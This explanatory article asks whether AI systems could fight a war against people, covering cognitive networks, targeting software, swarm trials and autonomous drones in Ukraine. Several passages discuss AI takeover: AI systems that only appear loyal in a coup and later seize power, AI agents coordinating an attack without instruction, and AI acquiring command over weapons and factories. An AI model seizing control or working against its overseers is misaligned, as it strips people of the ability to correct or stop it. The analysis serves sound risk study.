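# Cognitive networks, automated manufacturing and autonomous weapons: could machines fight a large-scale war against people?

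## What a war between machines and people would require

A war between machines and people would be a sustained, organised armed conflict in which one side consists of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the equipment they command, acting without orders from any human. No such war has taken place. Armies already use machines that navigate, search and sometimes attack with little human help, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists cheap autonomous robots that can cope with poor communications among the advances now changing warfare. But people still command, build and supply these machines. Whether machines could ever do without those people for long enough to fight a war depends partly on engineering and partly on how AI systems behave.

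The idea began on the stage with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and is about manufactured workers who revolt. Manuel DeLanda's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991) approached the subject through philosophy and the history of warfare and technology. Kevin Warwick, who built robots, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people, who might then be unable to stop them. A large part of his argument was that rival militaries in an arms race would keep giving their robots more autonomy, and that the pressure to do so would be hard to curb. Reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, John Durant replied that "we use the machines; they don't use us", and two reviewers in the journal *Human Physiology* pointed out that people could send other machines against the rebels. The publisher was also badly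 wrong to promise, in its blurb, robots with the brain power of cats within five years, but the arms-race argument does not depend on that timetable and has lasted. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a widespread expectation that military AI will set off arms races as states try to replace soldiers with autonomous systems.

### Automation, autonomy and AI agents

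An automated machine carries out steps its designers fixed in advance. A washing machine runs its programme, and a landmine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. An autonomous machine works out how to do its task in conditions its designers did not spell out, as a self-driving car does when a lorry blocks its lane. The difference is one of degree, and many machines have functions of both kinds. Autonomy in this sense concerns how a machine does a task, whoever set it. A drone that a commander sends to search a valley is acting on a human's orders even if nobody steers it.

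An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. An agent looking for a software fault might read the code, run a test and, if it fails, try something else, without a person approving each step. Agents are software, so they need equipment to move anything. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American research institute RAND, describes robots as "the arms and legs of a cyber-physical body" whose brain could one day be AI.

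One RAND report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Another, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), warns that the definition is contested, and that some definitions depend instead on whether a system could quickly reach superhuman ability. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely, partly for that reason. A war between machines and people would require AI that could do certain jobs well enough. That AI would not have to be AGI by definition, but people disagree about whether anything less could do all of those jobs.

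### What counts as a war

Political scientists have a definition of war that transfers fairly well to machines. It comes from the Correlates of War Project, which catalogues wars fought since 1816. According to Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*, the project's founders, David Singer and Mel Small, defined war as sustained combat between organised armed forces, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. Both sides must be able to fight, which separates war from massacre. If machines killed thousands of people who had no means of fighting back, the event would not count as a war, however catastrophic it was.

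The death threshold is harder to apply. Singer and Small counted only military personnel, and a destroyed robot is not a death, so the human side would have to suffer all 1,000 deaths. There is a precedent for counting one side only, because they originally counted just the state's own dead when a state fought an opponent that was not a recognised state.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets no such number. *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), an opinion paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, bases the existence of an armed conflict on the facts, regardless of whether anyone has declared war or why they are fighting. For a conflict with a non-state party, PreventionWeb's *Non-International Armed Conflict (NIAC)* gives the two accepted conditions: the party must be organised and the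 violence must be intense enough. A machine force could in principle meet both, although the lawyers who developed them presumably had groups of people in mind.

### Three conflicts that resemble it

A war between machines and people differs from similar conflicts mainly in that the machines are "acting on no human's orders". A rough test is whether any person could call the machines off.

Machines could clearly fight a large-scale war against people in a conflict between states that both use them. Each government would direct its own force, and the war would still be between governments, however few soldiers were in the field. Vermeer and colleagues set this case aside in a footnote because their subject is robots turned against the society that uses them. They consider an enemy state's robot army a more familiar military problem.

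In a coup carried out with a machine army, the machines would also be doing what a person wanted. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Robots that fully replaced soldiers and obeyed a single leader would remove that check. A head of state might openly insist on this loyalty, or the head of an AI company might secretly build it into systems that the military later adopted.

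The distinction is less clear when that person is mistaken about who is in charge. Forethought allows that a plotter might seize power with AI systems that only appeared loyal, and that the coup might last until those systems took power for themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong forum post that introduced the report, described a harder case, in which the AI systems are almost certain to end up in control but keep a human leader in place for a while because it helps in international politics. If the machines would not obey the leader's order to stand down, they are already acting on nobody's orders, but the leader and everyone else might not find that out until the leader gave the order.

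The last related scenario is accidental escalation between the automated forces of two states. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, calls it a "flash war". Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he compared it to stock-market flash crashes, in which trades follow one another within milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but an article in Foreign Policy (2018) observed that battlefields have no equivalent. EFF, the American digital-rights group, sees the danger in how opposing nations' systems would interact, which it expects to be too complex for anyone to model. In a flash war, every machine might be following its own side's instructions. Both governments could order a halt and would probably want one, but the order might come too late.

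These distinctions would affect how a government should respond. In 2025 Smith and colleagues ran four exercises in which about a dozen players, among them current and former US officials, acted as a committee of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If China had done it, players wanted an assertive response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could not pursue all of these at once. Role-play is not evidence that such an attack is likely, and 26 deaths would fall far short of Singer and Small's threshold. But the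 exercises suggest that a government could badly misjudge its response by mistaking one kind of conflict for another.

### A force that stops obeying

A force that a state launches and then cannot control is harder to fit into the definition. In *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, Albader (2023) imagines a government that deploys an autonomous weapon to save lives, but the weapon immediately malfunctions and attacks everyone, including civilians. Albader argues that the government is still responsible, because a state is always responsible for malfunctions of its own weapons.

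A state could be legally responsible for a runaway force it no longer commands. If Albader is right, such a force might even start an armed conflict between two states, in the legal sense, by crossing a border. The ICRC paper holds that only acts attributable to a state can start one, and the force's acts might well qualify even if nobody in the government wanted them. Attribution would establish who owes compensation, but not whom to negotiate with.

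The recall test is not enough on its own, because nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight, yet it still does what the gunner intended. A machine acts on no human's orders only if people cannot call it off and it is also pursuing a goal that no person gave it. A force that loses radio contact and continues its assigned mission is therefore still part of a war between states.

Albader's malfunctioning weapon has gone beyond its orders, but a war also requires organised and sustained violence. If the weapon fires at whatever is nearest until its ammunition runs out, the episode is an accident, however many people it kills. A whole force that ignored recall orders, kept its units working together, picked new objectives and found fuel and spare parts would be fighting a machine-versus-human war, even if a state had originally launched the force.

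### The six requirements

Six conditions would have to hold at the same time for the machine side to fight a war that fits the definition and to keep fighting after its first stocks ran out.

1. Coordination: its machines share information, divide up tasks and adjust to losses without human commanders.
2. Weapons: it has machines that can select and attack targets without a person's involvement.
3. Production: it can replace the machines and ammunition it loses, including the parts and materials that go into them.
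4. Physical labour: machines do the repairing, hauling, refuelling and building that people do now.
5. Command: AI systems control the networks, weapons, factories and robots involved, and the human owners cannot take them back.
6. Goals: the AI systems have aims that lead them to fight people, when they might obey, bargain or wait.

Without coordination, machine attacks would be separate incidents rather than a war. Without weapons there may be sabotage or economic pressure, but no combat. Production and labour matter more the longer the fighting lasts, since a side that had captured full arsenals could manage for a while without either. People might do some of this work under threat, for pay or without knowing whom they served. Some writers even argue that an AI would not need robots at all.

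Michael Dyer, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave an example in Live Science's *Science Fiction or Fact* that shows how the requirements depend on one another. A factory that makes robots stops following human commands. People order its electricity cut off, but the robots running the power station refuse. People then order the trucks to stop delivering materials, but the drivers are robots too. The example works only because people have handed over every job the factory depends on, since a human crew at the power station would cut the electricity and stop the factory.

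In the same article, Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts doubted that anyone would hand over so much. He expected near-term systems to have specific abilities, such as monitoring a region and perhaps shooting, and thought none would replace a human general. His objection is mainly about command. AI agents can now do many kinds of tasks, which weakens his point about specific abilities. The rest is a prediction that people will be prudent, and it could still prove right.

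Coordination, weapons, production and labour are technical requirements, which engineers can test by building a machine and seeing whether it does the job. Goals are a matter of behaviour, and machines that met every other requirement would still not fight unless their aims led them to. Command is partly technical and partly behavioural. An AI system might take control of equipment, which would require both the skill and the disposition to do so, or people might give it control for their own reasons.

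Since all six conditions must hold at the same time, such a war cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. Multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake, because the conditions are not independent. A single advance in AI could improve coordination, factory work and robot repair, and an army that automated its weapons under competitive pressure might well automate its supply lines for the same reason.

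### How to judge what exists today

Three labels describe how near present technology comes to each requirement.

- Available now: someone uses the capability in regular operation, outside trials, and machines do the whole of the task.
- Demonstrated in part: a real system has done the task only in a trial, or only on a small scale, or only with people carrying out some of the steps.
- Not demonstrated: the evidence consists of designs, forecasts or simulations of machines that nobody has built.

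The label applies to the whole requirement, not to its most impressive component. In a car plant where robots weld every body while people fit the wiring and repair the robots, automated welding is available now, but production without people is demonstrated only in part. A manufacturer's announcement counts as a partial demonstration at most if there is no record of anyone using the product.

Goals have to be assessed slightly differently from the other requirements, because nobody builds hostility into a system as a feature. The evidence is whether AI systems have knowingly worked against the people in charge of them in ordinary use, only in tests that researchers staged, or not at all.

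## Cognitive networks: machines that sense, plan and coordinate

Engineers began working on coordination, the first of the six requirements, because data networks were becoming too complicated for people to tune by hand. In 2005 Ryan Thomas, Luiz DaSilva and Allen MacKenzie of Virginia Tech proposed a network that would tune itself, and called it a cognitive network. Their definition, quoted in the trade publication RCR Wireless, describes a network that monitors its own conditions and then "plans, decides and acts on this information", using what it learned from earlier attempts. Its goals are end-to-end, meaning they apply to the whole path that data travels rather than to any one device along it.

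Cognitive networks grew out of cognitive radio, which the engineer Joseph Mitola introduced in the late 1990s. An ordinary radio transmits on the channel someone has set. A cognitive radio listens for free channels, moves to one, and adjusts its signal as conditions change. But it does so for its own user, and two cognitive radios that each choose their own best channel may leave a third worse off. Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Networks* (2007), describes a cognitive network as one in which decisions serve the network as a whole rather than its individual components.

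### How the loop works

Suppose two sensors send reports to a headquarters, and each can use relay A or relay B. The link to B is more reliable, so both sensors use it. Then B becomes congested. The network can't measure congestion, but it counts the reports that arrive, and that number drops.

A conventional network that picks the most reliable link would keep using B, because the link to B is as reliable as before. A cognitive network works through five steps.

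1. Sensing: the devices report how much traffic is getting through.
2. Planning: software works out which other routes are possible and what each would do to the whole flow of reports.
3. Deciding: it chooses one, perhaps moving a single sensor to relay A.
4. Acting: it changes the settings on the devices.
5. Learning: it checks whether more reports now arrive, keeps the change if they do, and can switch sooner when the same pattern returns.

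The software can run in one place, on several devices or on all of them. In every version, people set the performance goal, either directly as users and operators or through applications, and the network works out only how to achieve it.

Ordinary networks also adapt, for example by routing traffic around a broken cable, but they follow fixed rules and don't learn from how well their earlier responses worked. A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another without an operator steering each one. It may need only simple local rules, such as "keep your distance from your neighbours and search where they have not", and it can cover a field without any machine mapping the whole area or learning anything. With a single central AI, one system would track the whole situation and send orders to machines that only carried them out. These categories overlap. A swarm is also a cognitive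 network if its members pool what they observe and learn from the results, and so is a central AI that manages its own communications this way.

### Linking sensors to weapons

The military counterpart moves information about targets. Sensors find something, software helps to identify it and match it with a weapon, and the sensors send back the result of the strike. If software ran every step of that loop and improved with practice, the machines would have most of the coordination they needed.

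The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes it in detail. Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Computer-vision models search the video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are still responsible for checking the labels. A user then selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the outcome on the video feed. More recently, large language models have let analysts question the system in plain English and ask for possible courses of action.

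So software does much of the sensing and some of the planning, and people make the decisions. This still saves a lot of labour. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 staff to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting unit that drew on more than 2,000.

Official figures on wartime use are impressive but hard to interpret. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the war with Iran. That count does not show how many were the right targets. Stanley put the number of users at over 50,000. (CSIS extrapolated its figure of roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every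 six months.) He credited the systems with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds" in one passage, and with cutting the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours in another. These may be different stages of the work, but he was also asking Congress for money.

Maven is part of a larger effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to connect American forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit by the US Congress's watchdog, gives a more modest picture of the effort than the grander descriptions do. The effort is a concept rather than a system. Its original slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely view this as unrealistic. Analysts in operations centres were still reading data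 off one system and typing it into another, a practice known as "swivel chair" analysis. The Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress, and each service was pursuing its own projects.

Some of this has probably improved since, because Maven replaces much of the manual copying of data between systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) describes a request for more than $1.5 billion to give more of the armed forces access to Maven, and a proposal for a new office that would combine Maven with related software. But CSIS still considers the full concept unrealised.

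A machine side might have only some of the same trouble. GAO found that overly restrictive secrecy rules were a significant hindrance, and an AI system that had stopped obeying people would presumably ignore those. It would still have to deal with incompatible data formats if it was trying to run equipment that different services had bought over several decades. AI agents that write software well might build the missing connections faster than the Pentagon has, though they would need access to the equipment first.

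### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's battlefield network, Delta, works at great scale in a war against a capable enemy. It is a shared digital map with tools for video, planning and messaging. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, troops add more than eight million objects to the map every month, and the system carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. An AI platform called Avengers automatically detects enemy objects in those streams. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* gives its average detection time as 2.2 seconds and its accuracy as 70 per cent for "unique units". If that means three in ten identifications are wrong, somebody has to check them.

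People also do most of the work that follows. Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command* describes a module called Target Hub, in which users create targets and assign them to whoever will strike them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025) explains that headquarters use another module, Mission Control, to assign zones of responsibility, manage drone flight paths and coordinate drone crews with air defence and electronic warfare units. Delta gives all these people the same picture of the battlefield but does not command them.

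The ministry's figure of 6,600 targets a day is the average for June 2026, when troops logged about 200,000 drone strikes, nearly double January's total. Units earn points for strikes recorded in Delta, which gives them a motive to overcount, although the ministry describes the strikes as confirmed. Even if every entry is accurate, the figure measures how much of the war Delta records and is little evidence of how much of it software runs.

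### How many robots one person can supervise

Human attention is scarce in all these systems, and robotics researchers have a simple formula for how far it stretches. They call the number of robots that one person can manage the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. The extra one counts the robot the person has just finished with.

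An imagined robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of its supervisor's attention. The supervisor can attend to nine other robots during those 9 minutes, so the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can supervise, is 10. If the supervisor had 110 robots that each still needed 1 minute, every robot would have to work alone for 109 minutes at a time.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) presents the result as an upper bound for identical robots that do not depend on one another. The real number is usually lower. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich point out that each added robot also makes the others harder to supervise, because the supervisor has to remember what all of them were doing. They also show that a designer can raise a robot's neglect time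 just by slowing it down, since it then takes longer to get stuck, but the slower robot may be useless. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), including Goodrich, have since revised the formula in *Fan-Out Revisited*, offering a model that they consider more accurate than those based on neglect time.

Robots in a swarm are not independent, as the calculation assumes, and this can raise or lower the amount of supervision they need. Robots that have to wait for one another or share a crowded street need more, but a supervisor can also give one order to a whole group. If the 110 robots formed ten groups, and each group needed 1 minute of attention, 9 minutes of neglect time would again be enough. Software would manage the robots inside each group.

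### DARPA's swarm trials

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested this approach in a programme called OFFSET, which sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns on Army bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander sat in a building with no view of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table.

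In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*, Adams compares the commander's job to that of a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. A play might be an order to inspect the outside of a building. Central software called the dispatcher then chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task automatically. The team had written most of the mission plan beforehand, in phases, and the commander decided when to start each phase.

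The researchers wanted to know whether all this would overwhelm the commander. They recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and used an algorithm to estimate workload from the readings. It classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates. That is a low figure, but the measurements were patchy. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate visual workload. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so their results may not carry over to an ordinary soldier with a few weeks' training.

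IEEE Spectrum reported that one person effectively managed more than 100 vehicles, but Adams and colleagues report only 81 to 93 real vehicles on the main days of data collection, and their breakdown of the 93 adds up to only 86. The rest of the swarm consisted of 30 to 125 simulated vehicles. The largest deployment had 110 real drones and 30 real ground robots, but both commanders ran it together, and the researchers recorded no data on their workload. The trial is therefore good evidence that one expert can direct several dozen real robots along with many simulated ones, but weaker evidence that one expert can direct 100 real ones.

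The enemy was also easy to find, because coded tags that the robots' cameras could easily read stood in for hostile fighters, bombs and civilians. The exercise tested whether machines could divide up work in a cluttered town, but mostly did not test whether they could recognise what they were looking at.

The commander relied on other people, who swapped the drones' batteries after every 10 to 20 minutes of flight, set out the vehicles, watched for safety problems and passed messages by walkie-talkie. On the machine side of a war, robots would have to do these manual jobs and AI would have to do the commander's. Current AI agents might manage the commander's job, since they already do similar work in software when they choose from a menu of actions and revise a plan, but OFFSET did not test this. A high fan-out shows that machines need little human attention, but the machine side would have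 to work without any, even in rare situations for which nobody had written a play.

### What limits coordination

OFFSET's robots communicated over a mobile-phone network that required a clear line to the base station, so buildings regularly cut them off. An enemy would cut them off deliberately by jamming, which is radio interference that blocks or corrupts the links and navigation signals a machine relies on. A receiver can pick out a friendly signal only if it is strong enough compared with everything else on the same frequency, and in open air a signal weakens with the square of distance. The signal from a jammer 1 kilometre from a drone is therefore nine times as strong at the drone as the signal from an equally powerful friendly transmitter 3 kilometres away.

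Cognitive radio is a partial remedy for jamming, because it can switch from a jammed channel to a free one. DARPA showed in live military experiments as early as 2010 that up to 100 such radios could form a network that repaired itself. But a jammer may follow the radios to their new channel or jam the whole band, and radios without a free channel have to wait or change location.

A network's operator can cut off users without any jamming. In January 2026 Russian developers were extending the range of drones by fitting them with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* assessed that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to target Ukrainian supply lines. A machine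 force that depended on a commercial network would be vulnerable to the same kind of block, unless it controlled the network or the company did not know whom it was serving.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, limits even an undisturbed network. If 1,000 drones each sent video at 4 megabits per second, a modest rate, their commander would need 4 gigabits per second of radio capacity. Drones that process the video on board can instead send a short message such as "vehicle, this location". This saves nearly all the bandwidth, but the commander has to trust that the message is correct, and each drone needs a better computer.

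Delay matters most when machines move fast. A signal takes roughly half a second to travel to a headquarters and back through a satellite in high, geostationary orbit. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time, and more while the headquarters makes a decision. Low-orbit satellites and local radio links cut the delay greatly, but the machine itself generally still has to steer and avoid collisions. A plan for the next hour can come from far away.

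The most capable AI models run in data centres, which are large, fixed in place and use a lot of electricity. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. Ukraine keeps Delta's servers in foreign countries, which has protected them from Russian strikes, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, but Delta can be difficult to use where internet access is limited. The Pentagon plans to spread its computing over large national centres, regional centres and portable units of up to 1 megawatt that would work even when disconnected from everything else, though smaller computers generally have to run smaller models.

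### Central or distributed command

A central commander can see the whole battle, assign machines to different targets, and move reserves to where they are needed, but the force depends on that commander surviving and staying connected. Distributed command avoids this weakness by letting machines coordinate among themselves, though it creates others. If 100 machines communicated directly with one another, they would need 4,950 links, compared with 100 links to a centre. Designers avoid this by having each machine communicate only with its neighbours, which slows the spread of information. If jamming splits the group in two, both halves may attack the same target, or each may leave it to the other.

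Using copies of one AI would reduce this problem but not remove it. The copies would reach the same decision from the same information, and they could agree beforehand on what to do if they lost contact. But machines in different places observe different things. If only one of two identical copies has seen a bridge collapse, they will make different plans until they can communicate again.

Most practical designs mix the two. In OFFSET, a central dispatcher assigned tasks and the robots navigated on their own, so a robot behind a building could continue its last task but not receive a new one. A machine force would probably need a similar mixture, with enough planning ability in the field to carry on for hours or days without the centre. That would be difficult, and jamming would make it harder. Human armies deal with the same problem by telling junior officers the purpose of an operation,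 so that they can improvise when the radio fails.

### How close existing systems come

Coordination has been partly demonstrated under the test for readiness. Sharing information is the strongest component, because Maven and Delta do it every day in war for large numbers of users. Machines in OFFSET also divided up tasks and stood in for one another when batteries ran down, but OFFSET was a trial, and a human commander chose the tasks. The Pentagon's newer swarm project, Swarm Forge, is still in testing, and Stanley describes it as only "semi-autonomous".

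Software is moving into staff work faster than into command. Stanley counted over 60,000 AI agents on the Pentagon's general AI platform, but his examples were searching the US legal code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents coordinated an attack without anyone telling them to, but they did not have to move vehicles or find fuel. Coordination would count as available now only if a force in regular service had lost some of its machines and its link to headquarters, then divided the remaining work among the surviving machines without anyone approving the new plan.

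## Autonomous weapons: machines that select and attack targets

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most military drones do not meet this definition, because a person watching a video feed picks the target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that an autonomous weapon need not use AI, and that warships have for decades carried guns that, in automatic mode, fire at anything approaching with the speed and course of a missile. Those guns work partly because hardly anything else over open sea moves like a missile. Machines at war with people would also have to find targets in towns and fields, where a lorry carrying shells might look the same as one carrying vegetables.

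### How lawyers and armies define them

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and uses force against it with no person intervening. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the ICRC adds that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, applies to weapons that "can select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. The two definitions are nearly the same, but because of the word "can", the directive also covers a drone that is able to pick its own targets when its operator is picking them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so its wording may since have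 changed.

Diplomats have been working on another definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a long argument over the verb "identify". The chair of the treaty's expert group had proposed covering systems that can "select and engage a target". By December 2025 the group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage" one. A system must do all three to count, so if a person identified the targets and software did the rest, a government could argue that the weapon fell outside the definition. The draft still covers a weapon if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if it only damages objects.

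The word "target" is vague too, since it could mean one tank or every tank in a valley. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding on this point just before the group adopted its final report in September 2026. If the people planning an attack have singled out a particular group of targets, such as one formation, they have made the choice. If they have only named a category and left the system to determine which objects in it to attack, the system has made the choice. The chair also recorded that a weapon's capabilities matter and its intended purpose does not.

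### Who chooses the target, and when

The chair's distinction gives a practical way to sort the drones that armies now use.

| Mode | Who chooses the specific target | When | If jamming cuts the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person | At any time until impact | The attack usually fails |
| Terminal guidance | A person | Shortly before impact, when software takes over the steering | The drone continues towards the chosen target |
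| Autonomous selection | Software, within an area and category that people have set | After launch | The attack continues, because the drone needs no link |

The Ukrainian and Russian armies jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Terminal guidance partly solves this problem by having software steer the drone through the last stretch, after an operator has found and marked the target. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, although the distance is usually much shorter. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) puts it at 500 metres for many drones in Ukraine. In Salon, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, describes a Ukrainian drone that lost contact with its operator in November 2025 and still hit what was probably a Russian tank, which the operator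 had already selected.

With autonomous selection, the operator sends the weapon to an area, where it searches for a target that matches a category its software has learned to recognise. Such a drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one with terminal guidance. The two differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice of target, but someone watching the drone fly past cannot see either difference.

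### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers often describe the same differences by a person's place in a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody can intervene.

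These labels indicate that a person is present but not how much the person contributes. +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported that two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel, generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israeli military rejects that description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If an officer had only seconds to review each of hundreds of targets generated by a system, the officer might approve nearly all of them and would still be "in the loop".

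The label can also change during flight. A supervisor who can stop a drone is on the loop, but is out of it once jamming cuts the link. With terminal guidance, a person is in the loop when choosing a vehicle but out of it for the last few seconds, so they can't stop the attack if a bus pulls in front.

Governments also disagree about how much control a person should have. McAuliffe reports that Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the final stages, whereas Russian officials emphasise being able to alter the system, switch it off or limit the types of target it can attack. Turkey told the UN expert group that human control should not mean constant, direct control throughout a weapon's use. The group's December draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which can be interpreted broadly, and does not use the term "loop". According to *Россия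 не сняла возражений*, a Russian-language news report by RBC-Ukraine, delegates from the United States and Russia spent about 15 hours amending the text in September and removed a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that human control becomes an illusion once a drone flies without a link to its crew, because nobody can verify what it saw or attacked. This claim seems too strong for a drone that flies for a few minutes over a small area its crew has studied. It is more convincing for drones that can search larger areas for longer.

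### Libya and Bakhmut

The first widely reported case came from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting there in 2020, and the press, including newstes.ru's *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия* (2021), described its findings as the first attack by autonomous drones. The panel described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, but it did not show that any of them had used this capability to choose a target in that battle. The manufacturer has said that an operator has to order each attack. The case is therefore weak evidence that a machine has chosen whom to kill.

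A trial near the Ukrainian town of Bakhmut is a better candidate. It took place around mid-2024 and became widely known in June 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes ten drones striking a field and killing at least two soldiers, and thinks this was probably the first time that autonomous drones killed people. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the area that users select.

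The main evidence that software chose the targets is the account of Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones for a living. McAuliffe notes that other reports described the drones as preprogrammed. If people had entered the positions beforehand, they chose the targets and the drones merely flew to them. Even on Kokhanovskyy's account, the software's task was fairly easy. A crew that wants to destroy everything in a field needs software that can detect people and vehicles, but it doesn't have to tell which of them are enemy soldiers.

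### The V2U

Russia's V2U drone has apparently been in regular service, with reports of it in the field since early 2025. Ukrainian analysts examined wreckage and found a small computer designed to run AI software. According to McAuliffe, the V2U can recognise objects, track them and select potential targets, and it is set up to attack without an operator once in the air. The versions that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that would suggest an operator was in control.

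The missing equipment suggests that nobody could have picked a target after launch, but it does not show how a particular drone found its target. A drone without a radio might select a target from its camera images, or it might fly to a place that its crew entered before take-off. Ukrainian analysts also controlled the wreckage, and Ukraine is at war with Russia, which built the V2U. The V2U is therefore strong evidence that Russia fields drones capable of selecting targets autonomously, but weaker evidence of how often they do so.

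### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best-documented case is the strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. None of the drones transmitted radio signals. One missed the station's propane tanks, which were most likely its target, and blew up against a wall of an apartment block, close to where people had taken cover. The blast fatally injured three of them: Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

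The evidence is unusually good because the computers in two of the drones were not encrypted. Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images that the drones used for navigation and the code that specified what they had been trained to attack. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that the strike was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting. The investigators and officials who described the wreckage were Ukrainian, so the evidence comes largely from one side of the war.

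Accounts differ over how much the software chose. Hindustan Times, following the New York Times investigation, reports that the operators designated no target and left the drone to find something in a category it had been trained on. McAuliffe writes that the operators selected the petrol station and the software picked only the final aim point, which she considers less autonomous than what the V2U can do. The two accounts agree on most of the facts, including that people sent the drones towards the station. They differ mainly over whether the "target" was the station or a tank inside it.

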